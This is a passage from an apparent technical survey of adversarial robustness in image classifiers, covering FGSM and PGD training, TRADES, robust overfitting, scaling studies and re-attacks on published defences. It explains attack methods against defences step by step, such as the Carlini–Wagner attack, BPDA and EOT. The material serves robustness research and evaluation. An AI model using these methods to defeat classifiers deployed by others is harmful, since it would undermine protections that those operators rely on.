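| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

They named the failure in the 0% rows "catastrophic overfitting". The network first becomes somewhat robust, and then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images.

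Wong and colleagues called random-start FGSM as effective as PGD training, but their table shows a gap of 4.6 percentage points. They based the claim on a 2017 result of 45.8%, which came from a different network and a weaker test. The robustness was real, at least on MNIST, where they used an exact verifier on small networks to prove 96.8% of the test images safe at a budget of 0.1 after FGSM training, and 96.7% after PGD training.

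*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) examines one collapse closely. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The collapse would have looked like a sudden success if only FGSM accuracy had been measured.

FGSM finds the exact worst change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by taking the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass through the data. Before that, PGD never raised the average loss more than 5% above what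 FGSM achieved. FGSM training works at first because the gradients of a newly initialised network are already well aligned.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to a filter like this in deep networks.

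### How to prevent the collapse

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it gave the network more varied examples, since FGSM from the original image moves every pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by altering PGD training so that every pixel in the final example also moved by the full budget. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety was not what mattered.

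They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate for small changes. If so, a shorter step should work just as well without randomness. With training stopped before any collapse, FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, close to the 45.6% for random-start FGSM and well above the 36.4% for FGSM with the full step of 8/255. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, a 2023 paper, also reports that FGSM with a step of 4/255 did not collapse.

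*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that a random start helps training recover after a collapse has begun. In its experiments, FGSM without random starts also produced a robust network if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Both explanations imply that randomness is unnecessary, and they are compatible because one concerns how often collapses happen and the other concerns recovery from them.

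Random-start FGSM can still collapse when the attack budget is larger or training is longer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it worked up to a budget of 9/255 but gave 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. A designer can stop training just before the collapse, but when Wong and colleagues did this with ordinary FGSM, clean accuracy was only 71.1% and robust accuracy 38.9%.

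A more direct fix is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign, which adds 1 minus the cosine to the training loss. This penalty pushes the network to keep its gradients pointing the same way near each image. With it, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets as large as 32/255 or in runs of 200 passes. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM, which is roughly six times as long as ordinary training and just over half as long as PGD with 10 steps.

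Extra PGD steps make a collapse less likely but do not rule it out, since two-step PGD training also failed at larger budgets. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, the budgets researchers normally use there. The number of steps needed therefore depends on the budget and the data, and a result from CIFAR-10 at 8/255 may not apply to other budgets or datasets.

### The TRADES loss

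The min-max objective trains the network only on altered images, so designers have no direct control over how much clean accuracy they give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an exact identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss. For a classifier with two labels, −1 and +1, whose score f(x) is positive when it chooses +1, the network minimises the average of

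φ(f(x) · y) + max φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ).

The function φ is a smooth penalty that is large when its argument is negative. In the first term, f(x) · y is negative when the network mislabels the original image, so this term rewards clean accuracy. In the second term, f(x) · f(x′) is negative when the network gives the original and the altered image different labels. The maximum runs over all altered images x′ within the budget. The second term doesn't include the correct label y, so it rewards a consistent answer even if that answer is wrong.

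The number λ sets the balance, and smaller values give more weight to stability. In a toy example by Zhang and colleagues, the best solution for λ near zero gives every input the same label. No attacker can change that label, but it is right only half the time.

For more than two labels, the second term compares two lists of probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives this term as β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities for the altered and the original image. The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The factor β replaces 1/λ. PGD searches for the altered image that makes the divergence largest, so a training step has the same structure as before.

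Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 57% with TRADES, in a setting where earlier defences had reached at most about 47%. They also won a 2018 competition that drew around 2,000 submissions. For a year or so, TRADES looked like a large improvement over plain PGD training.

### Robust overfitting

Most of that improvement depended on when training stopped. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least don't get worse, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment from 2017 and recorded robust accuracy throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then declined to 48.6% while the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling.

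They found the same pattern on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

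Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the training attack stops working and the network is not robust even on its training images. In robust overfitting, the attack still works, and the network becomes more robust on the training images but less robust on new ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting, but robust accuracy still declined slightly in longer runs, so it did not prevent robust overfitting.

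Rice and colleagues then compared TRADES with plain PGD training stopped at its best point, which earlier work had not done. The published TRADES model, which its designers had taken from partway through training, had 56.6% robust accuracy. The PGD model reached 56.8% against the same kind of attack. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES themselves, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. They concluded that stopping early could match almost all of the recent gains from new training algorithms.

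Using the test images to choose when to stop training slightly inflates the result. That choice should be made with a separate set of images that plays no part in training or the final test. But both methods benefited alike, so this does not explain why they performed equally well.

Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, smoother learning-rate schedules and two ways of varying the training pictures, but none worked better than early stopping. Changing the size of the network did not remove the decline in robustness either. Only training with additional unlabelled images sometimes gave a more robust model than early stopping, though results varied widely from one point in training to the next.

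*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) extends the min-max idea to the network's weights. It proposes perturbing them adversarially during training, along with the images, so that robustness carries over better to new pictures. Early stopping alone adds about eight points on CIFAR-10, so a fair test compares any such method with a model trained without it and stopped at its best point. Comparing the two models at the end of training would attribute to the method gains that early stopping alone could have produced.

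Work by Li and colleagues from 2025 found that TRADES can mask gradients, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness. Talluri reports that this happens at particular combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, and that adding random noise to the training images reduces it. If so, a PGD test may overstate the robustness of some TRADES models, which complicates the method's ranking. It would also mean that the degenerate outcome Tramèr and colleagues found in one-step training can occur when training uses a multi-step attack.

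### Whether new attacks make better training material

Several of these experiments give some evidence about the value of new attacks as training material, but none fully isolates it. That would require training models on different attacks with equal computing time, then testing them all against a third attack.

Training against a stronger attack clearly improves robustness, up to a point. With the same network and number of passes through the data, Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained 30.7% robust accuracy from 10-step PGD at a budget of 16/255, and 22.2% from random-start FGSM with early stopping. But FGSM can reach modest targets in less computing time. With Wong and colleagues' faster training schedule, it needed 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while 7-step PGD needed 17. PGD's extra training time is worthwhile only for designers who want more robustness than FGSM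 can supply.

Changes to the training setup saved far more time than the choice of attack. The original PGD training code from 2017 took about 83 hours. On the same hardware, Wong and colleagues cut this to 17 minutes without changing the 7-step attack, by using a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

There is less evidence that variety helps. Tramèr and colleagues trained one version of Inception v3 with examples from two outside networks and another with examples from three. Adding the third network raised accuracy under the worst transfer attack only from 66.0% to 66.6%, and lowered accuracy under the white-box one-step attack from 70.0% to 56.7%. They attributed most of their method's benefit to the outside networks' fixed weights, and little to the diversity of the examples.

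The final test is the weak point in most of these comparisons, because researchers generally measured robustness with PGD, the attack that many of the models had trained against. The exact verification on MNIST avoids this problem, but the verifier could not finish in reasonable time at the full budget of 0.3 or on networks for larger images. The comparisons also cover only small pixel changes of a fixed size. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network dropped sharply once the budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

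New attacks helped more clearly by diagnosing why defences failed. The random-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues revealed that one-step training had damaged the gradients without making the network robust. Training on the attack did not solve the problem. A digit classifier they trained this way withstood the attack more than 90% of the time but had only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion made progress by measuring the misaligned gradients that the attack had exposed and designing a penalty against the misalignment.

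## Scaling studies: what adversarial training achieves, costs and misses

A stronger training attack makes a network more robust only up to a point, and since 2020 other changes have improved robustness more. Leading networks from 2024 and 2025 still train against ten-step PGD with the TRADES loss, which dates from 2019, but they are larger than their predecessors, train for longer and learn from tens or hundreds of millions of images. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy has risen from about 46% to about 75% since 2017.

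### The record on CIFAR-10

The starting figure is Mądry and colleagues' robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. By 2020, early stopping had raised robust accuracy under similar attacks to about 57%. The figures below are for AutoAttack, which usually gives slightly lower accuracy than PGD.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Additional unlabelled photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
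| 2021 | Generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Images from a better generator | 93.26% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Modified network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Larger network, more generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | Filter added to the previous network after training | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, much longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2020 and 2021 results come from two papers by Sven Gowal and colleagues, and Talluri lists both from the public leaderboard. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the 73.71% network for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

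CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few to prevent robust overfitting. Designers first added unlabelled photographs from elsewhere, using an ordinary classifier to guess the labels. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn from real pictures how to turn random noise into new ones. These models can generate as many training images as the designer has time for. Zekai Wang and colleagues used a better diffusion model in 2023 and gained more than four points.

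In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect of training on generated images. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small squares and compares the squares with one another, and changed only the share of generated images between runs. With real images alone, the network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the images were generated, clean accuracy rose to 94.4% and robust accuracy to 73.8%. With only generated images, robust accuracy was 73.6%.

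That is a gain of 17 points with no change to the training attack. Wong and colleagues had gained less than five points by replacing random-start FGSM with 7-step PGD. Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so other designs may gain less. Still, this is strong evidence that data has recently contributed more to robustness than new attacks have.

Wu and colleagues also varied network size and training time. Their base network reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A larger network reached 72.2%, and the base network reached 72.5% when trained three times as long. The larger network with five times the training reached 74.97%. The researchers used the final version of each network rather than picking the best one seen during training. When Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images alone, the final version scored about eight points lower than the best one, so generated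 images seem to have made robust overfitting much less serious.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets, the type of network that long dominated the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with between 6 million and 316 million weights. The training sets held from 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

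L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were infinite. A, α and β are constants, while B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula predicted the losses well on two sets of images that were not used to fit it.

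According to the formula, earlier designers had used networks that were too large for the number of images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million weights with the same total computation as the 2023 record-holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, and the record-holder scored 70.69%. Under the formula, network size and the number of images should increase at about the same rate when the images are good.

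Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. They estimate that approaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for their best network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations.

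The exact ceiling is doubtful because it is extrapolated from networks that scored no more than about 74%. It also applies only to one type of network, trained in one way on one dataset. Wu and colleagues' base transformer slightly outscored the 2023 WideResNet with just over half the computation per image, so a better design can shift the curve. The conclusion that scale alone is impractical is much safer, because it would hold even if the estimate of 10³⁰ were a thousand times too high.

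### Attacked images that fool people

Some of the apparent ceiling may come from the test itself. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled those altered images and were right about 64% of the time on average. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

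The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like a different object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object. None of the 727 is an adversarial example by definition, so they should not count against the network.

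Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid images help explain why nobody could score 100%, but not why the network does worse than people.

The study tested only three people, all members of the research team. CIFAR-10 images are so small that people mislabel some of them even when they are unaltered. The attack also targeted this network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that images computed on robust networks fool people more easily. An attack on a less robust network would probably have produced fewer invalid images, so the close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence.

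### How secure the latest records are

The leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 entry, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), adds a filter to Bartoldson and colleagues' network without retraining it. The filter is based on the idea that small variations inside a network carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them.

A network computes many internal values in groups called channels, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern.

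1. Run the training images through the network, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel.
2. Choose a small number α, such as 0.2.
3. Whenever a value lies within α × σ of its channel's mean, replace it with μ.
4. Leave all other values alone.

For example, if a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the filter changes any value from 1.8 to 2.2 to 2 but leaves 2.5 as it is. The filter raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. It gave an ordinarily trained network almost no protection, so it can only supplement adversarial training.

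Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks gradients. Inside the filtered range, a small change to the input value doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. They therefore designed an adaptive attack that favours changes the filter lets through. On a small network, the filter had raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 51.56% to 53.89%, and the adaptive attack lowered it only to 53.56%. A gradient-free attack also did worse against the filtered network than against the original.

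These results suggest much of the improvement is real. But the adaptive test covered only the small network, and its attack still relied partly on the gradients that the filter removes. A useful further test would compute adversarial examples on the record network with its filter removed, which leaves the gradients intact, and then try them on the filtered version. The last 1.57 points of the leaderboard record are therefore less certain than the other 73.71. Wu and colleagues' 74.97% doesn't depend on such a filter.

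In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) claims a higher figure, 76.4%, after replacing the last stage of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The new stage compares each picture with typical examples of each class, which it computes partly from the other pictures in the same batch. The figure comes from only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. Wang acknowledges that the design obscures gradients, and attacked it through two substitute models and with a method that needs no gradients. An attack built for the exact design might succeed more often, so the result needs independent testing before it can count as a record.

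MeanSparse also leads the ImageNet leaderboard, with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best network that Rice and colleagues trained in 2020 reached 37.3% under PGD. Generated images probably explain little of this rise, because 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks on the leaderboard used no additional training data. Newer network designs are a more likely cause. The leading network already had 59.56% robust accuracy before Amini and colleagues added the MeanSparse filter.

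### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 robust networks from the leaderboard. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, first against the best ordinary network and then against an ordinary network of identical design.

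| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Loss against the best | Loss against the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 networks) |

Losing a few points of accuracy can matter a great deal when ordinary networks make so few mistakes. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary network has 99.5%. A company that switched from the ordinary network to a typical one of the ten would get about 13 times as many errors on unaltered pictures.

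Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the networks and used a related design for another 94. Those approximate matches are less reliable, and at least one appears to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts the accuracy loss for the top CIFAR-100 network at 20.21 points, which implies that the related ordinary network scored 95.34%, but that is its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The exact matches avoid this problem, but only ten CIFAR-100 networks have one.

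Exact matches have a different weakness, because the two networks may have learned from different data. Many robust CIFAR-10 networks trained on millions of generated images, which greatly improved clean accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary networks might also improve with the same images, which would widen the measured gap in clean accuracy. Amini and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training one small network design both ways on CIFAR-10 alone. Clean accuracy was 94.4% with ordinary training and 84.6% with adversarial training.

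The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk over time. Among the leaderboard's ImageNet networks, average clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Some of the loss also came from poor settings. When Wu and colleagues reduced β, the weight that TRADES gives to stability, from 5 to 3, clean accuracy rose by about one point and robust accuracy rose slightly.

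### Larger budgets and other norms

Designers choose a budget before training, but an attacker can exceed it. Amini and colleagues used a stronger version of PGD to test their two small CIFAR-10 networks at a range of ℓ∞ budgets. The robust network was trained at 8/255.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
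| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 12/255 | not reported | 28.1% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 12.0% |

The ordinary network is almost useless against perturbations of 2/255. The robust network loses accuracy gradually as perturbations grow and keeps some protection beyond its training budget, but at twice that budget its accuracy is little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

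Robustness to attacks in one norm also carries over partly to another. The same robust network scored 60.0% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, although it had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. The leaderboard's networks average 53.4% in the ℓ∞ category and 76.4% in the ℓ2 category, so the small network is about four points below average on the attack it trained for and 16 points below on the other. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard networks are mostly larger. Talluri reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten CIFAR-10 networks, apparently the accuracy they lose when the attacker may choose the norm.

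### Changes that pixel budgets leave out

Rotating a picture by a few degrees hardly affects what a person sees, but it can turn a pixel beside a sharp edge from black to white, a change of 255 steps when the usual limit is 8. Shifting all the colours can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which changing hue and saturation reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

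They tested 36 ImageNet classifiers on visible changes of this broader kind, including coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and artistic versions of familiar things. The attacker did not use gradients or other knowledge of the networks. On average, a network with ten times as many weights was fooled about 13 percentage points less often. Ten times as much training data reduced the rate by only about three points, and part of that reduction may come from size, because networks trained on more data also tended to be larger. DINOv2-G, which was trained on a carefully selected set of unlabelled images, was fooled least, in 10.3% of cases.

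Some of the classifiers were image encoders, which vision-language models use to turn pictures into numbers they can relate to text. Two SigLIP encoders came close to DINOv2-G, while most CLIP encoders did worse than expected from the size of their training sets. Neither kind had been adversarially trained, so these results don't show how well they would resist PGD if they were. Adversarial training at that scale would take a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues note that researchers already doubt whether it is practical for large language and vision-language models, given how much compute it takes to make even a CIFAR-10 network moderately robust.

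One way to prepare a classifier for unforeseen image changes is to train it on several kinds at once. Zimmerli and colleagues tried a limited version of this by fine-tuning three copies of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with geometric masks. Two copies were trained on masks in two colour schemes, and one of these was also trained on random mask shapes. The training protected the classifiers against new shapes but not against new colours. Six people who labelled similar masked pictures averaged more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty.

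The experiment did not combine masks with pixel attacks, so it did not test how well a network could learn to resist both. Other researchers have combined changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation in a single threat model. Training on such a mixture covers the changes its designers thought to include, but the failure on new colours suggests that even a small omission can matter.

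### Attacks computed on robust networks

Adversarial training also has a side effect on transfer attacks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs on ImageNet with "free" adversarial training and compared them with ordinary versions. They computed adversarial examples on four small networks of each type, then tested those examples on eight larger networks of each type. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet.

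| Attack computed on | Accuracy of robust targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks computed on robust networks did more damage to both types of target. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar image features, so a change that defeats one tends to defeat the others. This may also be why images computed on robust networks are better at fooling people.

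The experiment used only one form of adversarial training, and the large budget probably exaggerates the effect compared with normal tests. If the pattern holds at smaller budgets, anyone who publishes the weights of a robust network also gives attackers a better tool against other people's networks. Testers who use transfer attacks to check for gradient masking should then compute them on robust networks as well as ordinary ones, because attacks computed only on ordinary networks may be too weak to reveal the problem.

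## Defences re-attacked by other researchers, 2017 to 2020

Adversarial training became the standard defence partly because most of its rivals failed when other researchers attacked them. In a re-attack study, researchers design an attack for each published defence they test, then compare the robust accuracy its designers claimed with the accuracy that remains under the new attack. The attackers have to accept the designers' threat model. If the designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes up to a certain size, an attack under another norm may be useful, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break.

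### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues turned it into a defence by using a network's own output to train it. For an image of a 7, the network learns from probabilities such as 90% for 7, 9% for 1 and 1% for 9, rather than from the label "7" alone. Defensive distillation reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped FGSM, which they had not originally tested.

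In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the attacks had failed. A network turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Distillation makes the scores very large, which stalls attacks in the same way that Croce and Hein later found with another defence. If two labels have scores of 0 and −200, the first label's probability rounds to exactly 1, and the attacker has no gradient to follow. Dividing both scores by 100 gives 0 and −2, which lowers the probability to 88% and restores the gradient.

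Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores in this way and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. For 96.4% of MNIST images, the distilled network then gave the wrong label they had chosen, after they altered an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. PGD raises the loss as far as it can within a fixed budget, but the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. It maximises

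L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖,

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ‖x′ − x‖ the size of the change. A large λ keeps the change small, and the attacker searches for the value of λ that gives the smallest successful change. A common choice for L is the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. If the correct label scores 8 and the best wrong one scores 5, L is −3, and the attack succeeds once L rises above zero. This difference does not pass through the softmax function, so large scores don't flatten its gradient.

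Carlini and Wagner also found that adversarial examples made for another network could fool a distilled network if the other network misclassified them with high confidence. The distilled network therefore still had adversarial examples. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that defensive distillation can count as gradient masking.

### Ten detectors

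Other designers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. They assumed that altered images differ from natural ones in some measurable way. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten by choosing a suitable loss function for each, and concluded that the supposed differences were not inherent in adversarial examples. Later theory showed that detecting adversarial examples robustly is about as hard as classifying them, which helps explain why the detectors failed.

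They had included an attacker who didn't know about the defence only to show how weak some detectors were. They later regretted not making this explicit, and in 2019 they wrote guidance with colleagues that discouraged researchers from citing the study to justify testing a defence only against such attackers.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, to avoid picking only easy targets. It left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness.

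Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. In one-step adversarial training, the network instead learns to mask its gradients. The attackers defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table compares claimed and measured robust accuracy for five of the nine.

| Defence | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Claimed | Measured |
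|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. The last two defences, both forms of adversarial training, survived. Cascade adversarial training computes adversarial examples on one network and uses them to train a second. It survived largely because its designers had already tested it with a strong attack and claimed little robustness. At the same budget of 0.015, ordinary adversarial training with PGD keeps more than 70% accuracy.

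One of the seven was a detector that measured how far an image lay from its neighbours inside the network. Its designers had proposed it for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence. The attack they designed to evade it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. Within a budget of 0.015, these examples lowered the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

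### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three types of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence includes a step whose output changes in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the gradient there is zero.

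When a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one decimal place. One pixel starts at 0.52, and the classifier's loss rises by 3 for each unit increase in that pixel's rounded value.

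1. On the forward pass, round 0.52 to 0.5 and compute the loss.
2. On the backward pass, find the gradient of the loss at the rounded value, which is 3.
3. Treat the rounding step as if it had left the value unchanged. Its slope is then 1 instead of 0, and the estimated gradient for the original pixel is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The gradient is positive, so raise the pixel by a small step, from 0.52 to 0.54.
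5. Repeat. The next step takes it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the loss rises by 0.3.

With the true gradient of zero, the attack would never have moved the pixel. The general rule for a defence g in front of a classifier f is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x),

which is reasonable when g(x) is close to x, as it should be for a defence that only cleans up the picture. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a gradual slope.

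In BPDA, the forward pass has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and ineffective against PixelDefend. Even when applied correctly, BPDA often needs more steps than PGD does on an ordinary network, because each estimated gradient is slightly wrong.

Thermometer encoding on its own seemed to give 50% robust accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 0%. With adversarial training added, robust accuracy was 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the network against their own attack, which was too weak to teach it to resist BPDA.

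PixelDefend is an early form of purification. It uses a generative model, which has learned what natural images look like, to replace an image with a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the complete defence as impractical because gradients would vanish on the way through the generative model and the computation would take too long. BPDA made the attack possible without computing those gradients. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust. Later defences purify images with diffusion models instead.

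### Stochastic gradients and averaging

A defence that makes random choices for each image gives the attacker a different gradient each time, and following just one of them may lead nowhere useful. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from several random draws at every step:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · [∇ₓL(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓL(tₖ(x))].

Here t is the random transformation, t₁ to tₖ are k separate draws of it, and L is the loss for the correct label.

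Suppose a defence randomly shifts the image in one of three equally likely ways, and the loss gradients for one pixel are +5, −1 and −1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so an attacker who uses one random shift at a time will lower the pixel two times out of three. But the average gradient is +1, so raising the pixel increases the loss on average. Averaging the gradients before each step makes PGD raise the pixel.

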